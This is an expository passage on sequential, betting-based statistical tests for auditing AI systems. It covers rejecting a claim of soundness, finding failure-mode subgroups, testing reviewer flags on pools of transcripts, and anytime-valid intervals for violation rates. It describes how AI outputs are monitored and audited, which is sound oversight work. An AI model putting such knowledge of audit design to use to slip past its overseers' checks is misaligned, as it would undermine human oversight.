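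The method resembles betting against the claim that the system is sound. The auditor starts with one unit of money. After each observation, the auditor multiplies the current total by the probability of that result if the system is faulty, divided by the probability of the same result if the system is sound. If the system is sound, the bets don't make money on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The auditor can therefore stop and reject the claim if the total reaches 20.

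Zhou and colleagues test whether a system has a failure mode, meaning a large enough group of inputs on which average performance falls below a threshold. In their experiments, the group had to cover at least 5% of inputs, and the tests sometimes reached a conclusion after as few as 20 observations. The tests do not estimate the overall failure rate, and an auditor who deliberately looks for difficult cases couldn't estimate it without correcting for that choice. Passing an audit shows that a system is robust only if the auditor was good at finding failures.

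Their basic test uses yes-or-no scores, so it could take answers about pools, though they didn't try this. Suppose reviewers flag at most 2% of clean pools, and the company bets that they will flag 10% of the pools from some task. Each flag multiplies the company's money by 5, and each pass multiplies it by about 0.92. Three flags within the first 24 pools would be enough to reject the claim that all the flags are false alarms. The company could test one suspicious task after another this way, as long as it carried its total forward instead of starting again after each loss.

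A company estimating a rate can also stop whenever it chooses, but the interval is wider. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses an interval for the rate of violations that remains valid however many samples the user takes. If 3 out of 100 pools of 32 transcripts are positive and every answer is correct, the interval's upper limit on prevalence is about 0.69%, compared with 0.28% when the company fixes the number of pools in advance.
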